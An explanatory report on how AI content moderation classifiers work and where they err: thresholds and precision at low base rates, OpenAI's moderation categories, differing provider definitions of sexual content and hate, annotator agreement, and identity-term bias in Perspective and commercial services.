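# Who Decides What Counts as Harmful Content in AI Systems

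## How AI content filters work and how they make mistakes

AI content filters keep chatbots, image generators and other AI products from taking in or producing material that a company has ruled out, such as sexual content, hate or instructions for weapons. They also block material that hardly anyone would object to. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in the technology newsletter Understanding AI, gives an example from June 2026. The writer typed "What is protein?" into Claude Fable 5, a language model that Anthropic had released that week. One of the model's filters flagged the question and sent it to a less capable model. A day or so later, Fable 5 answered the same question normally.

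A provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is a company that builds an AI model or moderation service and sets its content policy. A deployer is a business or person who builds a product on a provider's model. Most policies name classes of content to restrict, called harm categories, such as "sexual" or "hate". People disagree about where those categories begin and end, and the provider's definitions apply to every deployer and user unless someone changes them.

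The case for having filters is easy to make. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting abuse images. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 campaign in which attackers, probably backed by a state, used Anthropic's coding tool to attempt break-ins at roughly thirty organisations. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports a family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. Harms of this kind result from under-blocking, which means passing content that a filter should restrict. Filters can also over-block, restricting content that should pass.

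### Where a restriction can act

Filtering can begin before a model is trained. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, the company runs classifiers over its training data to keep out harmful or sensitive material, including sexual content involving minors. A classifier is a program that assigns content to categories, usually with a score between 0 and 1 for each. OpenAI described a similar step for GPT-5.6 in 2026. Outsiders can hardly detect a mistake at this stage, because no user receives a flag and the only effect is that the model has less text of that kind to learn from.

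Providers also train the model itself to refuse all or part of some requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's policy staff working with the teams that fine-tune its models, and consulting a crisis-support organisation so that Claude would discuss self-harm with care instead of declining outright. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) examined how models handle books that people have tried to restrict, and found that outright refusal was not the main form of moderation. The models varied their warnings and hedges by type of book, which a count of refusals would almost entirely miss. How much they varied them depended heavily on how the question was framed.

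Providers use classifiers, separate from the model, to check both prompts and outputs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card describes a monitor that checks the user's text and images and can stop generation, then checks the finished picture and can withhold it. Anthropic can stop a reply, but it can also add instructions that steer the reply or, as with the protein question, pass the request to another model. The user may see an error message, a blander answer or a notice that another model answered.

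Finally, companies can act against a user's account. Anthropic lists warnings and, in severe cases, termination among its measures, and OpenAI's guide for developers suggests that they use moderation results to intervene with accounts that submit flagged content. A person whose account is terminated by mistake loses everything they used it for, rather than the single answer they would lose to a mistaken block.

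OpenAI used its Moderation API, the classifier service it offers to deployers, as one of the filters on GPT-5's training data. A bias in that classifier could therefore affect both what a model learns and what a deployer later blocks.

### From a score to a flag

Suppose a novelist asks a writing app to continue a scene in which one character tells another, "I will kill you." Before the prompt reaches the language model, the app's deployer sends it to OpenAI's moderation service, which scores it in thirteen categories and subcategories. In this example, with invented numbers, the prompt scores 0.82 for violence, 0.35 for threatening harassment and close to zero for everything else. A category is flagged when its score is above a set threshold. If every threshold is 0.5, the prompt is flagged for violence but not for harassment, and that one flag is enough to mark the whole prompt.

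The deployer decides what happens next, and its software might block the prompt, send it to a human reviewer or let it through. OpenAI tells deployers to treat the scores as "signals for your application's policy, not as an automatic blocking decision". A deployer can also ignore the ready-made flags and set its own thresholds, say 0.3 for a children's homework app and 0.95 for a crime-fiction site, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

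A classifier's score measures its confidence that the content belongs in a category, so a score of 0.9 for violence does not mean that the content is very violent. In OpenAI's example, a single frame from a war film scores above 0.8. The scores can also change over time because OpenAI keeps upgrading the model behind the service, and the company warns that policies based on them may need recalibration.

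The novelist's line comes from *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2023), the paper that introduced OpenAI's system. Markov, Zhang and colleagues note that their scheme labels "I will kill you" as violence, although the same words may be acceptable in fiction. They built the classifier from a GPT language model, gave it a separate output for each category and trained it on examples that people had labelled. These human judgements are reference labels, the answers developers use to score a classifier as right or wrong.

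A filter trained this way can learn shortcuts, such as treating a social group's name as a sign of hate. An early version classified the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Another version could do the same with "all immigrants.", probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing that phrase were labeled as hate. The team then generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filling in either a social group or an object such as a black blanket, so that neither a group's name nor an insult would predict hate on its own. After the team added 69,000 such examples, the average score on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but some bias remained.

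Filters that rely on surface wording also let harmful content through. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as moderators, describes two failures. In one, a model flagged a harmless statement a person made about themselves. In the other, a model passed the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur or profanity. The model that passed this sentence raised few false alarms, so a low rate of over-blocking is poor evidence of good moderation.

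Lowering a filter's threshold makes it flag more harmful content but also more harmless content, and raising it does the reverse. A better model can reduce both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refused fewer harmless ones.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A false positive is content that a filter flags, or a model refuses, even though the standard in force allows it. Three measures describe a filter's mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of allowed content that the filter wrongly flags, recall is the share of forbidden content that it catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. When forbidden content is rare, a filter can have high recall and a low false positive rate but very low precision.

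In a paper first released in 2022, Markov and colleagues found that 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, or 400 in a million. A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate (assumed figures, not the paper's) would catch 360 of those 400 prompts and miss 40. It would also flag 1% of the 999,600 prompts that do not involve self-harm, which is 9,996. Only 360 of its 10,356 flags would be correct, a precision of about 3.5%.

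The result depends far more on the false positive rate than on the exact base rate, as the last row shows. Self-harm made up 0.09% of a separate random sample in the same paper. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is a somewhat different measure.

| Relevant prompts per million | Assumed false positive rate | Correct flags at 90% recall | Wrong flags | Precision |
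|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1% | 360 | 9,996 | 3.5% |
| 500 | 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4.3% |
| 900 | 1% | 810 | 9,991 | 7.5% |
| 400 | 0.1% | 360 | about 1,000 | 26.5% |

For half the flags to be right at the lowest base rate, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless prompt in 2,800.

The false positive rate, the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, varies with the filter and the test material. Zhang and colleagues report a 1% rate for a method in which Claude assesses the safety of its own conversations. The method also catches 78% of what a stronger classifier flags, but that figure measures only agreement between two AI systems. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of 33 filtering systems, found that the leaders in content moderation caught 93% to 96% of harmful items, with false positive rates from zero to 6.9%. It deliberately excluded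 borderline cases, and each test set had only 300 harmless items, so a filter that flagged none of them could still have a true rate of about 1%. In *Safety-Flag*, which used more varied material, general-purpose models wrongly flagged about a third of harmless items on average. Guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text breaks a content policy, raised fewer false alarms but could miss more of the harmful content outside their documented coverage.

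An average error rate also doesn't show which groups the errors affect. If prompts about one social group make up 1% of traffic and the filter wrongly flags half of them, the overall false positive rate rises by only half a percentage point. Markov and colleagues warn that such tools can wrongly flag a disproportionate share of discussions about groups that are often the targets of hate.

Published figures seldom show how often a filter makes mistakes. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its new filters would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Readers can't calculate the filters' precision or false positive rate from this figure without knowing how many of those sessions were harmless.

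### Three complaints that people confuse

Someone who objects to a flag may mean that the classifier misapplied the policy, that the policy is wrong, or that the provider never stated what the policy forbids. The classifier that blocked "What is protein?" was probably doing roughly what Anthropic had built it to do, even though the block looks like a misapplication. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it feared that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon.

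Anthropic's filters include a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway. Anthropic calls these blocks false positives. They are errors if the test is whether the request is dangerous, but the classifier is applying its rule correctly. In August 2026 the company reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses, then retrained the classifier on them. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the change in policy rather than from better accuracy, and the percentage alone does not show how much each contributed.

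Misapplication of the written standard is the only complaint that researchers can measure as an error without settling a dispute about values. They take the standard as given, have people label a sample by it, and count how often the classifier's decisions differ from the labels. The resulting error count applies only to that standard. For example, *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) counts some blocked requests that mention harmful procedures as false positives, but acknowledges that blocking them may be reasonable in many real settings.

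A perfect classifier makes things worse for someone who objects to the policy itself, because it enforces the disputed rule every time. The classifier's accuracy is irrelevant to whether the policy is right, though other evidence is relevant, such as whether the restricted content does any harm.

When a provider hasn't stated a rule, there may be no right answer to score a filter against. *GLiGuard* (2026) re-examined content that its small moderation model had passed but the reference labels marked as unsafe. One example was a cyclist's account of flipping over the handlebars and bending two fingers back. OpenAI's current violence category covers depictions of physical injury, so the label is defensible, but it is also reasonable to think that a cycling accident needs no moderation. The paper concludes that there is no clear consensus on whether personal stories of injury or past self-harm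 are unsafe, and that counting these cases as errors may overstate how much the model misses.

Carefully written instructions reduce disagreement between labellers but don't eliminate it, even among experts. Markov and colleagues found that labellers rely on their own judgement when instructions are imprecise, and held regular sessions to work through ambiguous cases. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate ChatGPT's replies in conversations about suicide and other mental health matters, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

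## OpenAI's moderation categories and the word "undesired"

The classifier that once rated "black women." as hateful applies categories that a team at OpenAI drew up in 2022. OpenAI gave developers free access to it that August. In *New and improved content moderation tooling*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) told them it would detect sexual, hateful and violent content and the promotion of self-harm, all of which OpenAI's content policy prohibited. Developers who used the ready-made flags were therefore applying OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) names the writing assistant Grammarly and the audio company ElevenLabs among the users.

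In their technical paper on the system, Markov and colleagues give two reasons for moderating what a model writes. A provider may want assurance that its models will not produce content its policies disallow. A customer may want control over content because the setting is sensitive, as in education, or to reduce "brand risk". Neither reason requires showing that the content is harmful. A bank, for example, can keep erotica out of its customer service bot just to avoid embarrassment. Markov and colleagues also hope that classifiers will reduce misuse, but they say in a footnote that misuse may mean uses "that the moderating body does not want to allow".

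"Undesired" is a fair word for a category built on those reasons, since it means only that somebody does not want the content, without specifying who. OpenAI has since moved to a stronger word. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the current model as identifying "potentially harmful content". Whether a text is harmful is partly a factual question that does not depend on what a company wants, but the change of word came with no new evidence about the effects of the older categories.

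### Five categories and their exceptions

The 2022 scheme has five top-level categories. Three have graded subcategories, and the lowest grade in each is an exception the scheme explicitly allows.

| Category | Undesired | Not undesired |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual (S) | S3: sexual content involving minors. S2: certain sexual acts that could be illegal in real life. S1: other erotic content | S0: non-erotic or contextualized content, such as medical or sex education material |
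| Hateful (H) | H2: threats or calls for violence. H1: derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements | H0.a: neutral statements about group identity. H0.b: hate speech in context, such as a quotation with commentary |
| Violence (V) | V2: extremely graphic violence. V1: threats, or support for violence | V0: neutral depictions of violence in context |
| Self-harm (SH) | Graphic descriptions of self-harm, or support for it | No exception listed |
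| Harassment (HR) | Content that people may use to torment or annoy someone in real life, or that makes harassment more likely | No exception listed |

Markov and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear and widely agreed categorization of undesired content, and that what counts as undesired varies with the use, the users and the region. They drew much of their data from a US-centric context and designed the categories to fit it. In a footnote to S2, the category for sexual acts that could be illegal, they write that the list most closely matched what is illegal in the USA.

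That footnote is the most visible sign of one country's norms, but it probably had little effect on what the service flagged. The classifier gives eight scores, one for each top-level category and one each for S3, H2 and V2. S1 and S2 share the general sexual score, so moving an act from one to the other would not by itself change whether a text is flagged. Still, S2 applies a law about conduct to depictions, even though a novel can lawfully describe many acts that would be crimes if someone committed them.

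Whether a text passes depends on the boundaries between S1 and S0, H1 and H0, and V1 and V0. These boundaries use words such as "erotic", "neutral" and "contextualized", which leave much to the labeller's judgment. Two people can agree that a war memoir is violent and disagree about whether its tone is neutral. A deployer might also send the service a single line of a novel's dialogue, with nothing to show that it comes from a novel. Self-harm has no listed exception, so a recovery memoir with one graphic passage would fall within the category as written.

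### How a judgement becomes a label

Markov and colleagues had almost no examples for some categories at first. For self-harm, they used GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, to write some. One prompt asked for a forum post in which a young teenage girl describes how a friend cut themselves the week before. The post had to contain the word "camera" and avoid the phrase "self-harm". The team labelled the generated text and used it to build the first version of the classifier and to train annotators.

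The team then sampled text from OpenAI's own traffic. Only 3.4% of random samples received any undesired label, so random sampling would have wasted most of the annotators' time. The team instead used active learning, in which the current model's scores help determine what people label next. The team chose some texts at random, some because the model scored them above a threshold, and some because their score was close to 0.5, where its predictions were least certain. About 40% of the texts selected this way received an undesired label.

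This also helps correct false alarms, because harmless text that the model wrongly scores high is likely to reach a person. The method is worse at finding harmful text that the model confidently passes, which reaches a person only through the random part of the sample.

The annotators worked from written instructions. In regular calibration sessions, OpenAI reviewed ambiguous cases and cases where outside annotators disagreed with its internal auditors, then rewrote the instructions with more examples and clearer definitions. When OpenAI checked the annotators' work, it treated the auditor's label as correct.

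For each category, the auditors graded OpenAI's annotators on ten texts that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the model had scored above 50%. A simple agreement rate on a random sample would have been of little use because hateful content made up only 0.17% of such a sample, so an annotator who never marked anything as hateful would be right about 99.8% of the time. The team used the audit results to retrain annotators in the categories where they did badly.

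The team also used models to check the labels. They periodically split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They then collected the texts where a model's prediction differed from the human label. Auditors reviewed a random portion of these texts, and if more than 30% of that portion was mislabelled, annotators relabelled them all.

These checks are sensible and catch real mistakes, but they give the same low score to an annotator who misreads the instructions and one who thinks the instructions draw the line in the wrong place. The second annotator had some influence, because disagreements from the calibration sessions were used to rewrite the instructions, but only over instructions that OpenAI wrote.

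### What the hate score measures

The classifier was plainly wrong about "black women." by the scheme's own standard. The phrase is a neutral reference to a group, which H0.a allows.

Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the classifier's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every possible threshold. A classifier that ranks every hateful text above every harmless one scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores roughly the share of hateful texts in the test set. At 0.551, the classifier was still making many mistakes. A further 60,000 labelled samples from OpenAI's traffic raised the score to 0.843, a gain more than twice as large as that from the synthetic examples.

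This figure is an average, so it can hide errors about a single group. Markov and colleagues say their system might still give higher hate scores to text containing "gay" and higher sexual scores to text containing "her". *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, reports both over- and under-moderation of hate speech aimed at groups. Other researchers have tested OpenAI's service on film and television stories.

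OpenAI has published little new evidence on bias since its 2022 paper. The fairness section of its 2026 document cites that paper and repeats the gain from the synthetic examples, which it attributes to "an earlier version of the model". It gives no error rates by social group for the current model. For hate overall, the current model scores 0.790, close to the 0.797 that the 2022 model scored on OpenAI's public test set. The comparison is loose because the newer table includes categories that the 2022 set did not label.

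### Three definitions of violence

The categories have changed since 2022, and the scope of the violence category can depend heavily on the verb used to define it. In the technical paper, the category covers content that "depicts or shows support for" physical violence, excluding the neutral depictions in V0. The notes to OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022), released with the paper, define it more narrowly as content that promotes or glorifies violence, or celebrates the suffering or humiliation of others. OpenAI's current guide covers content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", with no exception for neutral depictions.

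The current definition of violence covers a sober account of a battlefield death, but the dataset's definition does not. Under the paper's definition, coverage depends on whether the labeller finds the account neutral. The current wording also covers the war film frame that scores above 0.8 in OpenAI's guide. Annotators may work from longer instructions than these one-line definitions, so actual labelling may have changed less than the wording, but a deployer who wants to know whether war reporting counts as violence has only the wording to go by.

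OpenAI has kept the exception for sex education. It appears in the 2022 dataset notes, and the current guide excludes "sex education and wellness" from the sexual category. The current guide also includes two categories that OpenAI added in 2024. One covers "illicit" content, meaning advice on how to commit wrongdoing, with "how to shoplift" as the example, and the other covers illicit content that involves violence.

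The old definitions are also still used outside OpenAI. *ProGuard* (2025), which presents a safety filter for text and images, reprints the dataset's definition of violence, including the phrase "promotes or glorifies". Developers of other filters test them on the 2022 dataset, so a filter that followed OpenAI's current definition could be marked wrong on OpenAI's own examples.

Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *LionGuard 2* while evaluating a moderation classifier for the Singapore government. On a measure that combines precision and recall, OpenAI's service scored 77.1 out of 100 on the OpenAI dataset, while Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 scored 82.2. The change in definitions may partly explain OpenAI's lower score, as may the single threshold of 0.5 that the team applied to every system.

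Markov and colleagues had already seen how much such scores depend on whose categories define the correct answers. They compared their classifier with Perspective, a comment-scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, and called the result unsurprising. OpenAI's classifier did better on hate in OpenAI's test set, scoring 0.797 to Perspective's 0.691. Perspective did better on four of the five labels in Jigsaw's test set, including "toxic", where it scored 0.977 to 0.930.

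### Where other providers draw the lines

Microsoft's filters use four main categories: hate and fairness, sexual, violence, and self-harm. Microsoft defines "sexual" as language related to anatomical organs and genitals, "romantic relationships and sexual acts", and acts portrayed in erotic or affectionate terms. Under this definition, a sentence about a couple's wedding anniversary is sexual content. OpenAI defines it as content meant to arouse sexual excitement, which excludes that sentence.

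The gap is smaller in practice than in the definitions, because Microsoft also grades content as safe, low, medium or high. It rates mentions of family or romantic relations as safe and never filters safe content. Sex scenes in fiction and medical diagnoses can count as low, so whether they pass depends on the level at which the deployer starts filtering. Microsoft confusingly calls the "low" threshold the least restrictive, although it blocks the most, since it flags everything from low severity upwards.

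For hate, Microsoft's *Harm categories* describes a finer scale for text, from 0 to 7. Level 2 covers positive characterization or protection of identity groups, and level 3 covers prejudiced or stereotyping remarks. The coarser scale merges these two levels, as does the "low" grade in the four-step version. A deployer who filters from low upwards may therefore block praise of a minority along with prejudice against it. A deployer who uses the full scale could start filtering at level 3 and, if the classifier works as described, let the praise through.

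*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) collects the published definitions of 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks. The table below uses that collection for Meta and Google, and the providers' own documents for the rest.

| Provider | Sexual content | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meant to arouse sexual excitement, or promotes sexual services; excludes sex education and wellness | Based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste |
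| Microsoft | Anatomy, romantic relationships, sexual acts, erotic or affectionate portrayals | Attacks or discriminatory language about a group; the list includes gender identity, sexual orientation and body size |
| Meta (Llama Guard 3 and 4) | Responses that contain erotica | Demeans or dehumanizes people for sensitive personal characteristics |
| Google (Gemini filters) | References to sexual acts, or other lewd content | Rude, disrespectful or profane content |
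| Singapore government (LionGuard 2) | Ranges from factual sex education to explicit material, in two levels | Based on eight traits, including age and marital status but not sexuality |

A derogatory remark about gay people counts as hate under OpenAI's definition but as an insult in Singapore's scheme. Tan and colleagues told the language models labelling their data that sexuality "is not a protected trait here", citing the country's constitution and its fair employment guidelines. Google's Gemini filters put attacks on identity under harassment, while its guard model, ShieldGemma, puts them under hate speech.

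These differences do not always change what a user sees. LionGuard 2 can flag the remark whether it counts as hate or an insult. The label still matters to a deployer who blocks hate but allows insults, and to anyone who uses the flags to measure how much hate speech a service receives.

Providers also disagree about which subjects need a category. Llama Guard has categories for defamation, elections, intellectual property and specialized financial, medical or legal advice, none of which appears among OpenAI's thirteen. Singapore's scheme has one for conduct that is legal but "not socially accepted". For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tried to unify the categories of ten earlier safety datasets and ended up with 44. They note that hate speech can be a crime in Germany but is often constitutionally protected in the United States, and that some developers will accept a model that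 gives legal advice while others will find it too risky. They leave that choice to the benchmark's users.

All these lists can also miss the same situation. Egal and Taskin sorted the categories by what their definitions are about. Of the 144 clear enough to code, 104 describe what a model produces, 25 describe what a user intends, and 15 concern the user's own situation or the effect on the user. None covers a child who tells a chatbot that someone is hurting them. The lists repeatedly mention child abuse, but as content to prohibit.

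Egal and Taskin conclude that the taxonomies classify "what a model might be blamed for saying". That fits the two reasons OpenAI gave in 2022, assurance for the provider and control for its customers. The count of 104 is somewhat uncertain, because they coded twelve of OpenAI's thirteen categories as being about output. Those definitions refer only to "content", and the service scores users' messages as well as replies. The finding that a category is missing does not depend on that coding.

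### What agreement between annotators proves

Markov and colleagues accept that the boundaries between categories are inherently subjective, but argue that clear, concrete rules minimize subjective judgement and help annotators label more consistently. This argument has merit, because inconsistent labels make the classifier less reliable, and two users with the same text could get different treatment for no reason. A precise rule is also easier to criticize than a vague one, since people can see what it covers.

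But precise instructions only move the judgement from the annotator to whoever writes them. OpenAI's rule excludes sex education from the sexual category, while Singapore's rule puts factual education on sex in the category's lower level, as a potential concern for those under 16. Two groups of annotators could each follow one of these rules with perfect agreement and give a factual paragraph about contraception opposite labels. Agreement within each group would show that its members understood their instructions, but not whether the paragraph should be kept from a fifteen-year-old. OpenAI and the Singaporean state agency may also have had different readers in mind.

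Removing dissenting annotators or disputed texts can also produce high agreement. Tan and colleagues labeled their training data with the three language models that best matched six human annotators. They then discarded every text on which the models did not reach consensus, because the resulting classifier scored better. This is a reasonable way to train a small classifier on clean data, but the discarded texts probably include many of the borderline cases that users would later argue about.

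Markov and colleagues raise a version of this worry in the 2022 paper. They cite a 2016 study by Zeerak Waseem in which the authors, the amateur annotators and the expert annotators all agreed on only 14% of labels, mostly because the annotators did not see hate speech where the authors did. If a majority vote settles such cases, the people the speech targets may always be outvoted because there are fewer of them. Markov and colleagues call the harm "doubly grievous" when a system makes decisions about marginalized people and excludes their input.

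Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) kept each annotator's labels separate instead of merging them, and their classifier did as well as or better than similar ones trained on merged labels. It could also estimate how much people would disagree about a given text, which a deployer could use to send contested texts to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. Someone would still have to choose which annotators to hire and how much disagreement is enough to hold a text for review.

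## Perspective, drag queens and words for identity

Perspective, the comment-scoring service that Markov and colleagues compared with OpenAI's classifier, will close on 31 December 2026. Researchers have studied its mistakes for almost a decade, and much of what they know about how filters come to treat words for social groups as abusive comes from that work.

Jigsaw and Google's Counter Abuse Technology team built Perspective, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page, and released it in 2017 to score comments for "toxicity". That June, the New York Times announced that the tool would let it open most of its articles to comments by the end of the year, according to the news site OODA Loop. So a filter can also allow more speech, because a newspaper that can't pay people to read every comment may otherwise accept very few.

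*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. Perspective was free, and once it became the standard measure, researchers needed it to compare their results with earlier ones. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. AI developers also came to rely on it. Of the papers reviewed, 29 used it to remove text from training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models.

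Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition reflects a publisher's concern with keeping readers rather than preventing hurt. The assumption that toxic comments drive people away is also doubtful, since Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. They also found that the labellers' instructions were looser than the public definition and let them mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, even if they didn't expect anyone to leave.

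Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives two reasons for closing Perspective. AI has advanced, so "there is now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area", and Jigsaw's mission has moved on to other challenges. The announcement does not mention bias or accuracy, and it offers no direct help with moving to another service. Jigsaw had told users by 8 January 2026, when qixils (2026) posted its message to them in *Add Perspective API* on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

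After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun a study that used Perspective. Rerunning one was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions, so scores depended on when the test was run. When researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way.

### How a word becomes a sign of abuse

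Suppose a team collects 10,000 comments, and people label 1,000 of them as toxic. The counts below are invented.

| Word | Toxic comments containing it | Harmless comments containing it | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| train | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| idiot | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| gay | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| gay, after the team adds 250 harmless texts | 30 | 270 | 10% |

During training, a classifier predicts a toxicity score for each comment, compares it with the human label and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Words that appear more often in toxic comments, such as "idiot", gain a lot of weight, while a neutral word like "train" gains none. "Gay" appears in 3% of the toxic comments but about 0.2% of the harmless ones, so a positive weight on that word also reduces the error.

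A better classifier would put the weight on the insults that many of the 30 hostile comments also contain. But training moves the weight there only if relying on "gay" adds enough to the classifier's error, and 20 harmless comments add little. In some of the hostile comments, "gay" may itself be the insult and the only sign of hostility. For both reasons, the word keeps some weight of its own. When someone writes "I am a gay man", the other words don't change the score, and a simple classifier working from these counts returns 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags the sentence. This can happen even if the labellers labelled all 10,000 comments correctly.

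Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found the same pattern at Jigsaw. Early classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. In the 127,820 training comments, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in a test sample from the same source were toxic. If the training comments were toxic at the same rate, roughly 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about 11% of those containing "black".

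To remedy this, they added harmless text, as in the last row of the table. They took 4,620 passages containing the affected words from Wikipedia articles, assuming that encyclopedia text is rarely abusive. In a labeled sample of 1,000, 99.5% were not abusive. They balanced short and long texts separately, because toxic comments tend to be short. They also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages, to check whether extra data of any kind would help.

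They tested the models on 77,000 sentences made from templates, such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything". For each identity term, they measured how far its false positive rate was from the overall rate, and added up the gaps. The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the targeted passages and rose to 77.72 with the random ones. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The targeted passages removed less than a third of the disparity, and the method helps only with words that somebody has thought to list.

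Jigsaw used these techniques in later versions of Perspective. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that the bias around "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual" had shrunk but not disappeared. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of toxicity classifiers rating "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic.

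The bias also affected the testing of language models. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) filtered a model's training data for toxicity and then scored the model's output with Perspective. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the flagged outputs before filtering and 30.2% after. The filtered model may have produced less open abuse, so that Perspective's mistakes made up a larger share of the flagged outputs, even if the model wrote no more about gay people. One of the researchers read 50 outputs as a rough check and judged 34% toxic, 32% false positives and the rest unclear.

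### Drag queens and white nationalists

Few people talk in template sentences. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran Perspective on tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. They drew on studies of "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that LGBTQ people exchange to cope with hostility. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

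Whether the drag queens' high scores were mistakes depends on which of Jigsaw's standards applies. A joking insult between friends is not toxic under the public definition, because the friend is unlikely to leave the conversation. It could still be toxic under the labellers' looser instructions, because its wording is rude. The white nationalists' lower scores need a different explanation. A person can argue politely that some races are inferior, and a tool that detects rudeness can give that argument a low score without malfunctioning. Jigsaw designed Perspective to detect rudeness rather than hate speech, which is partly why it detects hate speech poorly.

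The study also measured only scores, so it cannot show that Twitter removed any of these tweets. Jigsaw advised sites against fully automatic moderation, and many comments with high scores would have gone to a human reviewer. Comparing accounts by their average scores also hides the effect of a threshold. Suppose every tweet from one account scores 0.4, while on another account four in five tweets score 0.1 and the rest score 0.9. The first account has the higher average, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag tweets only from the second.

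Dixon and colleagues point out that a biased score can even help people whose comments are scored too high, depending on how a site uses it. If the site deletes everything above a threshold, harmless comments containing "gay" disappear. But if moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and publish each one once they approve it, those harmless comments may appear sooner than everyone else's.

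### Errors in both directions

*Lost in Moderation*, an earlier audit that Hartmann also led, tested whether commercial services still had the problem in 2024. Between March and August of that year, the team sent more than five million queries to Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation API, Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. OpenAI has since replaced the model the team tested.

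The team used four text datasets that people had already labelled, each balanced between hateful and harmless examples. The table compares two of them. HateXplain contains short posts, and the hatred in them is mostly explicit. ToxiGen contains largely machine-written statements that imply hostility without slurs, such as a claim that people's worth depends on how much melanin is in their skin.

| Service | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed |
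|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Every service flagged far more harmless text when the hatred around it was explicit, and missed far more hateful text when the hatred was implied. The 33.2% miss rate given for OpenAI is probably wrong, because the audit also gives the service an accuracy of 70.3% on this test, which would mean that it missed about 54% of the hateful text.

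Google had the worst result for a single group. It flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The auditors' method may explain some of these false positives. They took the highest score among the categories they judged relevant, and their list for Google includes "Religion & belief". If they counted that category, Google could have correctly labelled a neutral sentence about Judaism as religious and still been marked as wrongly flagging it.

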